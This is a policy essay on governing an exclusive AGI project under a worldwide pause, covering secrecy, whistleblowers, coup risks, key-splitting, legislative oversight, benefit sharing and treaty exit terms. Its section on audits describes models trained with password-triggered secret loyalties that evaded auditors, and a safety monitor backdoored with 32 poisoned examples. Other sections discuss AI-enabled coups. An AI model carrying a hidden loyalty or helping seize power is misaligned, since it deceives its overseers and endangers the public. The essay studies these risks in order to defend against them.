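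Deciding what to keep secret is harder when a result makes AI both safer and more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an example. People compare a model's answers, and training then steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Christiano and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described the method in 2017, and it became a standard way to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It also made them much more useful. In an OpenAI study published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that anyone who had stolen the technique early could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

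Suppose an exclusive project discovered a similar technique today. Publishing it would make the lawful models everyone else uses safer, but it would also let small groups improve models they had already downloaded, without a large training run. The project should therefore not publish immediately. Inspectors would still need to see the technique, because the safety case would depend on it.

The project would still have to decide whether to publish a withheld technique later. The US Army made a similar decision in August 1945, when it released the Smyth Report, a general account of the bomb's physics. One test for releasing information was whether about fifteen competent scientists in a good college laboratory could discover it within a year. RLHF would probably have passed, since it takes two sentences to explain and builds on published work. Keeping such a technique secret would delay its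 rediscovery only briefly, and lawful models would go without it in the meantime. The treaty body should first measure how much the technique adds to the capabilities of models below the limit, lower the limit if necessary, and then publish. If a technique cut training compute a hundredfold and had taken years of experiments to find, the same reasoning would justify keeping it secret indefinitely, even if it also made models safer.

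The measurement would be uncertain. The 2022 comparison showed which answers people preferred, which is a poor guide to whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Even announcing that a safety technique exists would hint to other researchers where to look.

The access treaty partners need depends on what they are checking. They can verify how much compute the project uses from chip counts and power records, much as they would at a data centre outside the project, and they can test a model's abilities without knowing how the staff trained it. Nuclear inspectors worked with similar restrictions under the New START treaty, when Americans and Russians counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' design.

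Judging a safety case properly requires knowledge of the project's methods. If the United States and China owned the project together, their experts would already have that knowledge. If the United States owned it alone, China would have to either trust a safety case it could not fully examine or send experts who would learn how to build the model. A panel from neutral countries might help if its members accepted the same vetting and secrecy rules as the staff, but China would then be relying on the panel's judgement.

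### Protecting people who report wrongdoing

Inspectors will miss things that the staff know. The internal dissent channel deals with technical disagreements, but employees also need a way to report managers who are hiding a problem. American law gives employees who do this less protection in secret work than in most other jobs.

The main federal whistleblower law, passed in 1989, protects most civilian government employees who report lawbreaking or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It does not cover the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence agencies. Staff at these agencies have separate protections, which rely mostly on inspectors general and agency heads instead of the courts. An exclusive project's staff could therefore lose rights if the government placed the project under an intelligence agency.

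Several proposals would have private firms do the project's technical work, so the rules for contractors' employees matter. A separate law lets employees of government contractors report serious dangers to members of Congress, inspectors general and certain other officials, but it excludes many disclosures about work for intelligence agencies. A later law, passed in 2018, protects intelligence contractors who report through approved channels, but it gives them no ordinary right to sue. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of leading AI developers when they report catastrophic risks, but a state law cannot authorise anyone to disclose federal secrets.

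None of these laws protects an employee who gives classified information to a journalist, and American courts have not accepted public interest as a defence under the Espionage Act. Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, reported waste and illegal surveillance to inspectors general and congressional staff before he spoke to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies. They dropped all ten the next year and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but he had already lost his career.

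A government can also punish a whistleblower by withdrawing a security clearance, which ends the person's job without a formal dismissal. This retaliation is illegal, but since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, judges have generally refused to review whether withdrawing a clearance was right.

An AI project would add two difficulties. A correct warning that a model might be concealing its goals could still fail to count as reporting a "specific" danger, because nobody can yet show what the model would do. The treaty's inspectors might also be foreign officials, and an American who told them about a hidden training run could be prosecuted for passing secrets to another country.

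Congress would need to pass a law allowing people who work on the project to give classified warnings to the board, the treaty's inspectors and certain legislators. The law should cover contractors on the same terms as government staff and protect anyone who reports a reasonable belief that a model is dangerous or that the project has broken its limits. Employees would need access to lawyers with security clearances and the right to appeal the loss of their own clearance to a judge who could restore it. Other countries that owned the project would have to pass matching laws, or managers could move the most sensitive work to the country with the weakest protection.

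## Preventing the project's controllers from seizing power

Guards and inspectors help protect an exclusive project against thieves and disloyal staff, but they are much less useful against the people who command the guards. A president, the project's director or one of its member governments could use its AI to take power that nobody had granted them. Any AGI project carries this danger of power concentration, the gathering of military, economic or political power in a few hands. The danger is greater under a pause because nobody else would have comparable AI with which to resist.

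A pause also lets the project's lead over other developers grow. Suppose better methods triple every developer's effective compute each year. In a race, a leader that is one year ahead has three times the effective compute of its closest rival, and that ratio stays the same as long as both improve at the same rate. If a pause stops the rival, a project that started level with it has 3⁵, or 243, times as much effective compute after five years. Even a cautious project that improved by only 50% a year would have about 7.6 times as much. Effective compute is a crude measure of power, but this growing lead is a reason to keep the monopoly short.

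Hadshar and Davidson argue in a note for Forethought that merging Western AGI projects would concentrate power in three ways. Without rivals, the project would gather more resources, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose its wrongdoing. The public would get less access to advanced AI, because no competitor would force the project to sell better products sooner and more cheaply. The project would also grow closer to the executive, because the president can be much more involved in one project than in five.

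All three effects would be stronger under a worldwide pause. Hadshar and Davidson considered a merger that left Chinese developers in the race, so at least one other country would have had similar AI and experts who understood it. An exclusive project would have no such rival, and one like MAGIC would deliberately withhold its models from the public.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good, but their conclusion depends partly on the race with China, which a working pause would stop. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and accept that a higher risk could outweigh their worry about concentrated power. Someone who shares MIRI's much more pessimistic view of alignment could therefore accept their whole account of power concentration and still prefer one project to several. They think how well a project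 is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

### How AI could make a coup easier

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. About two and a half hours later, 190 of its 300 members had reached the chamber, and they voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited the vote to the citizens who resisted and to the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

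Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order, delay it or warn the victims. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could remove this protection. If AI systems did these people's jobs and obeyed only the person at the top, a coup would need very few willing people. The report also describes two other routes to a coup. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, before the government deployed them widely. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons.

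An exclusive project would, by design, give its controllers sole access to the most advanced AI, which they could use to seize power. It would also make it easier to build secret loyalties into AI systems, because every advanced system would come from the same builder. The risk that leaders could seize power using obedient AI soldiers and officials depends on how far governments let AI take over the army and civil service. A charter that kept the project's models out of both would be a real safeguard, though generals would press for exceptions.

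Some political scientists doubt that AI would serve autocrats so well. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that capable subordinates are best placed to overthrow a dictator, so dictators tend to appoint loyal mediocrities and govern badly. AI could help dictators watch or replace their subordinates, but Gunitsky is sceptical that it will free them from this problem. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, also argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as an instrument of repression. These doubts are stronger for today's systems than for AGI, which by definition could do nearly all the work of a secret policeman or a minister.

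A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to the coups report, argued that a plotter who used AI to seize power would also have to trust it completely, since few people would be left to control it. If the AI's goals differed from the plotter's, the coup would hand power to the AI. This risk might deter a sensible plotter, but an overconfident one would expose everyone else to the dangers of both a coup and an AI takeover.

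### Presidents, project leaders and host governments

A head of state starts with the most power, since a president already commands the armed forces, appoints senior officials and can keep much of what happens secret. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The estimates combine intuition with a simple model, and their ranges are wide.

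The reasoning matters more than the numbers here, because public ownership weakens the check that keeps the company figure low. A government is less likely to suspect its own laboratory than a private one, and it might rely on the laboratory's AI to analyse intelligence about threats, including internal ones. One of the two largest routes on nonplus's list is a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. In an exclusive project owned by one state, the two would work together from the start.

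The project's leaders would have no army, but they would understand the models better than any politician and could alter them during training. They might also persuade themselves that they were protecting the world from an irresponsible president. A charter therefore has to restrain the government while keeping the director accountable.

If several countries owned the project, one of them could take it from the rest. The host country has the best opportunity, since its police and soldiers are nearest to the chips. The United States did something similar with the atomic bomb. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States merged their efforts and promised not to use the bomb against anyone without each other's consent. British scientists then helped build it. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain off from most of the research. Few members of Congress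 knew about the agreement. Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. A partner shut out of an exclusive AGI project could not build its own AGI without breaking the pause.

### The first AGI builder as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. Somebody has to decide which instructions and principles the AGI follows, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say. If the AGI then quickly improves itself into a superintelligence, the board would control something far more powerful than any army. The board might use it to automate most of the economy, disarm other states without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. The board could choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to.

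The argument depends on a fast, sustained and concentrated burst of progress. Forethought does not claim to know whether one would happen, since competitors might catch up or bottlenecks might slow everything down. An exclusive project that obeyed its checkpoints could not have such a burst, because each step would need approval. But if one happened anyway, it would meet less resistance than in a race, because competitors would not catch up.

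Forethought considers a private company the least likely of the possible builders to end up ruling the world, since a government can take control of it. It still prefers a government project, because corporate boards were not designed to govern political power and a chief executive could outwit or ignore them. It also expects that a government would take over a successful private project, in haste and without partners. Forethought prefers a project run by several democratic governments to one run by a single government, so that if one turned authoritarian the others could oppose it.

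Forethought acknowledges that shared control has a drawback. Other countries can restrain a single state by threatening war or withholding the machines that make chips, but a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be much harder to restrain. It would therefore be safer for its members than for everyone else. Countries outside it might steal the models or attack the data centres while they still could, so Forethought would give them major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. The assurances are the difficult part, because outsiders would find it hard to believe that a coalition about to acquire overwhelming power would not use it.

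### Published rules for what the AI will do

The simplest safeguard is a public document that states what the project's models will refuse to do, whoever asks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against helping with coups. A model that followed such rules would not draw up a list of legislators to arrest or help train another model to have a hidden loyalty. Publishing the rules lets lawmakers object to bad ones in advance and lets staff recognise when a manager departs from them.

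Rules of this kind mostly stop people who use the model but cannot change it, including most ministers and generals, but the people who control its training can write different rules. They may not need to, since safety researchers often keep versions of a model without its usual restrictions for study. The charter should treat every unrestricted copy as a weapon and require each use to be recorded in a log that the project's director cannot edit.

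Rules can also fail because a coup seldom looks plainly illegal while it is happening. When President Yoon declared martial law in 2024, he claimed to be using an emergency power that South Korea's constitution gives the president. A model told to obey lawful orders would have had to decide that night whether his declaration was constitutional. Narrow rules would work better. For example, a model could refuse to help anyone prevent a legislature from meeting or a court from sitting, whatever legal argument they gave.

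### Audits for hidden loyalties

A published rule gives no protection if the model only pretends to follow it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) classifies secret loyalties by when they activate and what the model then does for its principal, the person or organisation it secretly serves. A loyalty might activate only after a particular password, or whenever the principal's interests are at stake. The model's behaviour can then range from a single planned act, such as inserting a flaw into software, to whatever it judges most useful.

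No one has found a deliberate secret loyalty in a widely used model. The closest public case came in July 2025, when users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 searched for the stated views of the company's owner, Elon Musk, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and arose from the model's information about its own origins. The behaviour was easy to notice because the model's searches were visible.

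Deliberate loyalties are harder to find. The research agenda describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained small open models from the Qwen 2.5 family to favour a principal under specific conditions. With a realistic amount of information, auditors who could only question the models failed to distinguish them from normal ones. Asking the models directly about their loyalty never revealed it, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

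Auditors cannot rule out a secret loyalty in a model by testing its answers alone. If the loyalty activates only after a random password of 16 lower-case letters, there are 26¹⁶, or about 4 × 10²², possible passwords, and an auditor trying a million a second would need more than a billion years to try them all. Auditors therefore also have to examine the training data, the records of who changed what, and the model's internals. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), they have one advantage because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. They can list the few people who could plausibly have arranged one and check whether the model treats any of them differently from similar people. This would catch broad loyalties better than narrow ones, which may leave hardly any trace until the password is entered.

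The audit tools need protection too. The research agenda reports that 32 poisoned training examples were enough to put a hidden flaw into one type of safety monitor without weakening its normal performance much. It recommends that governments buy AI from several suppliers and get testing tools from a source independent of the systems being tested. Under a pause, governments would have only one supplier of the most advanced AI, and any independent testing tools would be weaker than the model they examined. Since the project's models would help build their successors, a hidden loyalty that auditors missed in one model could pass into every later one.

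Controlling access to training is therefore more promising than searching the trained model for a secret loyalty. No one, including the director, should be able to change the training data or code without approval from someone in a separate chain of command, and the project should keep enough records for outsiders to repeat parts of the training. IAPS's *AI Integrity* (2026) treats freedom from secret or unauthorised changes as a basic security requirement alongside confidentiality. The two requirements can conflict, because the secrecy that prevents theft also hides an insider's changes from people who might notice them.

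### A lock with five keyholders

Dividing control among several people protects against any one of them. Suppose the project encrypts its model weights and gives parts of the key to five people, any three of whom can unlock the model. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for doing this in 1979. The key is *a*, the height at which the curve *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*² crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives a different point on the curve. Any three of these points determine the curve, and therefore *a*. Two points fit infinitely many such curves, and in the version that computers use, they reveal nothing about *a*.

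Now suppose a president wants to use the model illegally. The five keyholders come from the executive, the legislature, the courts, a partner government and the treaty body, and each has an independent 10% chance of going along with the order. The chance that at least three agree is about 0.9%. If some of the keyholders owe their positions to the president, and each of those has a 90% chance of agreeing, the protection disappears quickly:

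| Keyholders the president appoints | Chance that at least three of five agree |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| One | 4.7% |
| Two | 22% |
| Three | 78% |

If the three appointees always obeyed, the chance would be 100%, and the other two keyholders could not affect the outcome. An inspector who checked only the number of keyholders would still count five and report that the system was working. The power to dismiss is as dangerous as the power to appoint, and so is control over a keyholder's salary, security clearance or bodyguards. The charter should have five different institutions each choose one keyholder for a fixed term, and if a keyholder leaves early, the same institution should choose the replacement.

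The charter can also require fewer people to stop the model than to start it. If three keyholders must agree to unlock it but any one can lock it again, a president who controls three keys must still keep the other two keyholders from locking it. If each of them has the same 90% chance of resisting, there is a 99% chance that at least one locks the model. Under a pause, this protection is well worth an occasional needless stop.

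Keys protect a model much better in storage than in use. While the model is running, the chips have to work with unencrypted weights, which an engineer with access to the machines might copy unless the hardware hides them. The keyholders also have to know what they are approving. If they have no staff of their own to check, the project could get three honest keyholders to unlock the model for a coup by telling them the job is a safety test.

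### What Congress's atomic committee could and could not do

Legislatures can supervise secret work if the law gives them enough power, and the United States has tried this with a nuclear monopoly. The 1946 law that created the Atomic Energy Commission also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with 18 members from both houses of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), which examines whether the committee would be a good model for overseeing intelligence, calls it one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress.

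The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy drew its power largely from information. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", so members learned about decisions while they could still change them. Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work in 1954. All bills on atomic energy went to the committee. From 1951 the commission had to submit certain plans, such as those to share secret data with another country, and wait 30 days before acting, which gave the committee time to block them. The committee's senators also questioned nominees to lead the commission, and agreed to John McCone only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run it.

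The rest of Congress gained much less. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. He found out only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971. A 1974 file in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library records that many members of Congress felt poorly informed about atomic energy, although the Joint Committee published many unclassified reports.

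The committee was also too close to the programme. Its members shared a mission to develop nuclear power, and from late 1949 they pushed a cautious commission to expand. In the early years they usually defended the commission against criticism from elsewhere in Congress. The committee's relations with the commission and the Pentagon shocked Symington, especially the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who was promoting nuclear submarines. Another member, Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission.

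Supporters of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy saw its closeness to the atomic programme as a benefit. According to the CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a paper arguing against a similar committee for the agency, Senator Mike Mansfield thought the public trusted the programme because it knew that reliable members of both houses were watching it. An AGI project would want the same trust, but would deserve it only if some of the members overseeing the project were willing to say no. In the 1970s, as concern about reactor safety grew, other committees took over parts of the Joint Committee's work. Congress abolished the committee in a law approved in September 1977 (U.S. Congress, 1977).

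A committee for an exclusive AGI project should copy the duty to inform and change much of the rest. Its members should serve limited terms, unlike the Joint Committee's, and include some who opposed the project. It would need technical staff who had never worked for the builders. It could not have the same kind of veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a law. Congress could instead bar the project from passing certain checkpoints until another law permits it, or fund only one stage at a time.

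Judges could check whether the project keeps to its charter, but in secret cases they hear few arguments against the government. The court that approves American surveillance for foreign intelligence usually heard only from the government between 1979 and 2012, and it refused only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. The court is less weak than those figures suggest, because officials often change or withdraw an application when a judge objects. A court for the AGI project should have a permanent opposing lawyer with full clearance and access to independent experts. It would also have to rule quickly. In 1952 the Supreme Court moved exceptionally fast and still took eight weeks to rule on Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

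### Limits on money and lobbying

An exclusive project could become extremely rich by selling what only it can make. Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting its right to earn money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. These limits would stop project leaders from buying the goodwill of the legislators who supervise them. They would do little to restrain a head of state, who has other sources of money and can influence legislators without paying them. Contractors and former employees could also lobby on the project's behalf, so the ban would have to cover contractors as well.

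Sending the profits to the government solves one problem, but a state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, even if nobody attempted a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their people partly because they depended on their work and taxes. Some oil-rich autocracies, which tax their citizens lightly, are a partial precedent. Norway is an encouraging exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. A charter could cap the share of any government's budget that comes from the project and send the rest to a fund that the government in office cannot spend.

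### Restricting the project to pre-training

Another safeguard would narrow the project's role. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting it to pre-training and safety tests, and requiring it to share models close to its best with several private companies. Those companies would adapt the models to particular uses and compete to sell access. The project would still need to do some post-training to run its tests, but it would sell nothing to the public, so it could not charge monopoly prices or shape each product to favour itself. The companies would also employ many experts who worked with the models every day and might notice something wrong.

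This arrangement addresses the public's loss of access better than any of the other safeguards. It protects less against secret loyalties, because a loyalty installed during pre-training could reach every company's products at once and might survive the changes each company makes to the model. It also leaves the project with the strongest model. For the arrangement to work, that model could be only slightly stronger than the ones the project shares, but the project's managers would always have a security reason to widen the gap.

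The design is hard to combine with a pause because several companies would hold models above the legal limit, or at least have deep access to them. That gives thieves more targets and makes the ban harder to enforce. Hadshar and Davidson's other idea for limiting a leader's advantage is to make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. This has the same drawback. Under a pause, the project could instead keep the weights and run the companies' adaptations on its own guarded chips. But the companies would then depend on the project for access, and a government planning a coup could cut them off.

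### States that can shut the project down

Each country that owns a joint project could have the power to stop it, or a shutdown could require several of them to agree. The fewer countries a shutdown requires, the harder it is for plotters to prevent one. If ten countries own the project and any three can shut it down, plotters have to control or intimidate eight of them to keep it running. If a shutdown requires six countries, plotters need only five. A low threshold makes needless shutdowns more likely, and a member might threaten one to win a trade concession, but this kind of blackmail is less likely if three countries have to agree to it than if one can act alone.

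The kill switches in Forethought's Intelsat-style plan might fail in a coup, because the host government could arrest the foreign officers who operated them. The chips could instead be designed to stop unless enough countries sent a new authorisation code every week, on paper or a sealed device, so that arresting the officers would end the supply of codes. This would require chips that a determined government could not modify, which nobody makes yet. Spreading the hardware across several countries would also help, because no host could then seize more than its share. However, a copy of the weights and part of the hardware might be enough to use the model.

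The last resort is to destroy the data centres. Placing them far from cities would reduce the number of deaths and make the threat more believable. The threat would still deter a small host country more than it would deter the United States or China, so the most valuable joint sites should be in neither of those two, even though both would want to host them.

### When the project is stronger than its overseers

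All of these safeguards could fail together if the project became stronger than the institutions that enforce them. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power, and they had seen no plan that came close to answering this. When the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, he returned the steel mills he had seized the same day. He commanded the army and the court had no troops, but he needed the cooperation of officials, soldiers, Congress and voters. A president with an obedient AI workforce would need their cooperation much less.

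One reply is that the project would not become that strong overnight, so its overseers could act first. How long they had would depend on how much AI sped up the project's research. Suppose the controllers stop obeying the rules when they are two years of ordinary research away from AI that could defeat everyone else. If AI doubles the speed of research, everyone else has a year to respond. If it makes research ten times as fast, they have 73 days, and at thirty times they have 24 days. An overseer that needed two weeks to discover the violation and eight weeks to get a court ruling would take 70 days, which is just in time if research is ten times as fast but far too late if it is thirty times as fast. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed limit on AI-accelerated research would serve a political purpose as well as a technical one, by giving overseers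 more time to act. The same reasoning supports capping the project's models well below superintelligence and letting overseers stop the work before going to court.

A second reply is to strengthen the overseers along with the project. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar favoured giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A legislature with its own copy could analyse the project's records as quickly as the executive produced them. But a copy from the same builder might have the same hidden loyalty, and a president could claim that national security required withdrawing it. The legislature and the courts would need to run their copies on hardware they controlled, with their own staff, before any crisis began.

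Defenders of a public project also point out that leaving AGI to private companies may be no better. No company earns as much as 1% of world GDP today, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, but that could change quickly if one of a few private laboratories built AGI first. Its chief executive would answer to a board and some shareholders, but not to voters, a legislature or treaty partners. Hadshar and Davidson accept that the extra danger from a single project depends on how concentrated power would become without it.

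That is a good reply to those who prefer today's race, but it does not show that the exclusive project is safe. Several companies can expose one another, and the government can still intervene, whereas a public monopoly combines the AI with the state's existing powers. The comparison favours the project only if different institutions actually hold the keys, appoint the overseers and control the off switches. The comparison also omits a full halt, under which no president or chief executive would have an AGI to seize power with.

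## Sharing the results and ending the monopoly

A pause with an exclusive project would require most governments to give up advanced AI while someone else kept building it. They would want a share of whatever the project produced and a credible promise that its monopoly would end. Existing proposals cover these two points in much less detail than chips and inspections.

### What other countries would get

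*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, describes three things a leading AI state could share: the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. A pause rules out most sharing of resources, because only the project may build above the limit. One exception is the "compute bank" that Hausenloy and colleagues mention, a pool of computing power that outside researchers could use remotely while MAGIC monitored their work.

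A country that can use a system but doesn't own it depends on the owner, who can raise the price or cut off access. Clare and colleagues point out that leading states may see this dependence as an advantage. Money is more flexible, but it gives the recipient no influence over what the project builds.

Few countries have a frontier developer, so most would be giving up the chance to build a frontier AI industry more than an existing one, and they might accept modest benefits in return. The United States and China would give up much more, and the main benefit to each would be that the other had stopped too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest.

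Some proposals rely more on penalties for staying out. Under MIRI's draft agreement, only members could own large numbers of AI chips, so the reward for joining would largely be permission to keep running existing models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a proposal under which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

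Forethought's Intelsat-style plan is the most specific about money. It would reserve 10% of equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population. The table uses invented figures to show what this might mean if 180 countries with a combined seven billion people qualified and the project distributed $1 trillion a year in profit.

| Country | Yearly payment | Per person |
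|---|---|---|
| 1 million people | $285 million | $285 |
| 100 million people | $990 million | $10 |
| 1.4 billion people | $10.3 billion | $7 |
| United States, from its 52% stake | $520 billion | About $1,500 |

The American figure is partly a return on investment, since the United States would pay about half the costs. Even so, ten dollars a year is not much for a country whose workers might lose their jobs to the project's systems. Dividing the whole reserve by population would help large poor countries but give small states less reason to sign.

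Payments to governments may never reach the public. A treaty could require each country to pay part of the money directly to its people, as Alaska has done since 1982 with dividends from its oil fund.

### MAGIC's order of release

MAGIC would start with narrow systems for particular scientific tasks. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first results to extend those of AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, and they hope for advances against cancer and ageing. MAGIC would have to verify that each result was safe before releasing it. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so every member could have the results.

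The project would often do better to share its models' results than the models themselves. Even a narrow model that designs proteins for medicines might also design toxins. DeepMind has put more than 200 million predicted protein structures in a free database, which scientists can use without running the model. MAGIC could likewise publish the formula of a drug and keep the system that found it private.

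A drug's formula is useful only to countries that can test and manufacture the drug. Hausenloy and colleagues cite TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, as a precedent for giving poorer countries access to medicines. The precedent is discouraging because the treaty, which took effect in 1995, required members to grant patents on medicines, and poorer countries had to campaign until 2001 for a declaration confirming their right to override those patents in a health crisis. MAGIC's members should settle their rights to its discoveries before it makes any.

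Work on general-purpose systems would begin later, and only if MAGIC judged its systems safe enough. Hausenloy and colleagues expect such systems to automate a large share of paid work and say members would have to distribute the gains fairly, but they give no formula. Miotti's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, commits its members to work out later how to share the benefits. By then, states that had already stopped building AI would have less to bargain with.

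### Who decides on release

The MAGIC proposal does not specify who would decide when a system is safe enough to release. The checkpoints in Hastings-Woodhouse's design all come before public release, so they do not settle this either. Forethought would leave release to a two-thirds vote of the member governments.

The safety board could veto an unsafe release, but governments would choose who may use the model. They would be tempted to disguise a political refusal as a technical one.

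In June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (Human Events, 2026), relaying a New York Post story, said the block covered even America's closest allies. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026), OpenAI limited the release of a new model on June 26 at the administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that the government had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model.

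Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July the Trump administration was choosing which organisations could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' republication of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The security concern may well have been genuine, but the allies had no right to see the evidence and nobody to appeal to. They had to rely on other companies' models or older ones. Under an exclusive project, they would have no competitor to turn to.

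Forethought's draft treaty would leave a refused state in a similar position. Members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether a non-member was in good standing, so the governments that owed the benefits would also decide who qualified for them. If only the nine founders held voting shares, the United States could make that decision alone. A refused state could complain or withdraw. It could also threaten to stop supplying the chip industry if it made something essential to it, but most countries don't.

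A charter could give countries better recourse when the project refuses them access. The project would have to explain each refusal within a fixed time, and an arbitration panel with security-cleared experts could examine the evidence. If the panel found no special risk in that country, the project would have to offer it the same access as everyone else. While the case continued, the project could pay the country the estimated value of the access it had lost. The project would then lose money by making false safety claims, and even a country refused for good reason would receive some compensation.

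The project could also promise members access to its older models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a hypothetical crisis in which an American system can do almost all remote work and China threatens war unless development slows. The two countries agree on inspections, mostly of American sites, and China might receive the previous generation of models or a direct share of the economic gains. In an exclusive project, the previous generation would still be above the legal limit, so members should use those models on the project's guarded chips and never receive the weights.

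### How earlier treaties ended

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives the most thorough treatment of how to end an AI pause. It assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap the compute used in training. They would raise the cap each time they met what Finke calls a relaxation condition. Meeting a termination condition would end the agreement.

Finke begins with arms and environmental treaties:

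| Treaty | Duration | Notice of withdrawal | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Until at least the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | 3 months | North Korea, though many states dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
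| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1985 and 1987) | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
| START (1991) | 15 years, renewable for 5 | 6 months | Nobody |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, renewable for up to 5 | 3 months | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
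| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody |

The table differs from Finke's account in two places. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, not six, and the naval treaty ended in 1936, not after 24 years.

None of these treaties defines success or ends when its members achieve it. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave early. Negotiators of an AI pause therefore have many examples of withdrawal clauses to draw on, but hardly any of conditions for relaxing the pause.

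### Finke's criteria and ratings

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in descending order of importance: accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies work hard to satisfy its wording. It preserves sovereignty if it leaves a government a plausible way out when that government's view of the risks changes, since a government without one may cheat. It is verifiable if there is no doubt about whether it has been met, and it has precedent if it has worked in earlier treaties.

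The last column of the table converts Finke's ratings into a rough score out of 30. Low is worth one point, medium two and high three. The points for accuracy are then multiplied by four, those for sovereignty by three and those for verifiability by two. Finke gives only the order of importance, so the weights are invented.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | Score |
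|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 23 |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low | 21 |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium | 19 |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High | 19 |
| Global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low | 18 |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | 17 |
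| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium | – |

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It scores best because it addresses the danger directly, but someone has to measure it. A council of experts could estimate the risk of catastrophe, though governments may weigh unemployment or war differently from the council. The test could instead be a specific achievement, such as a mathematical proof that a system cannot produce certain outputs, or a complete account of the concepts a model uses to reach its answers.

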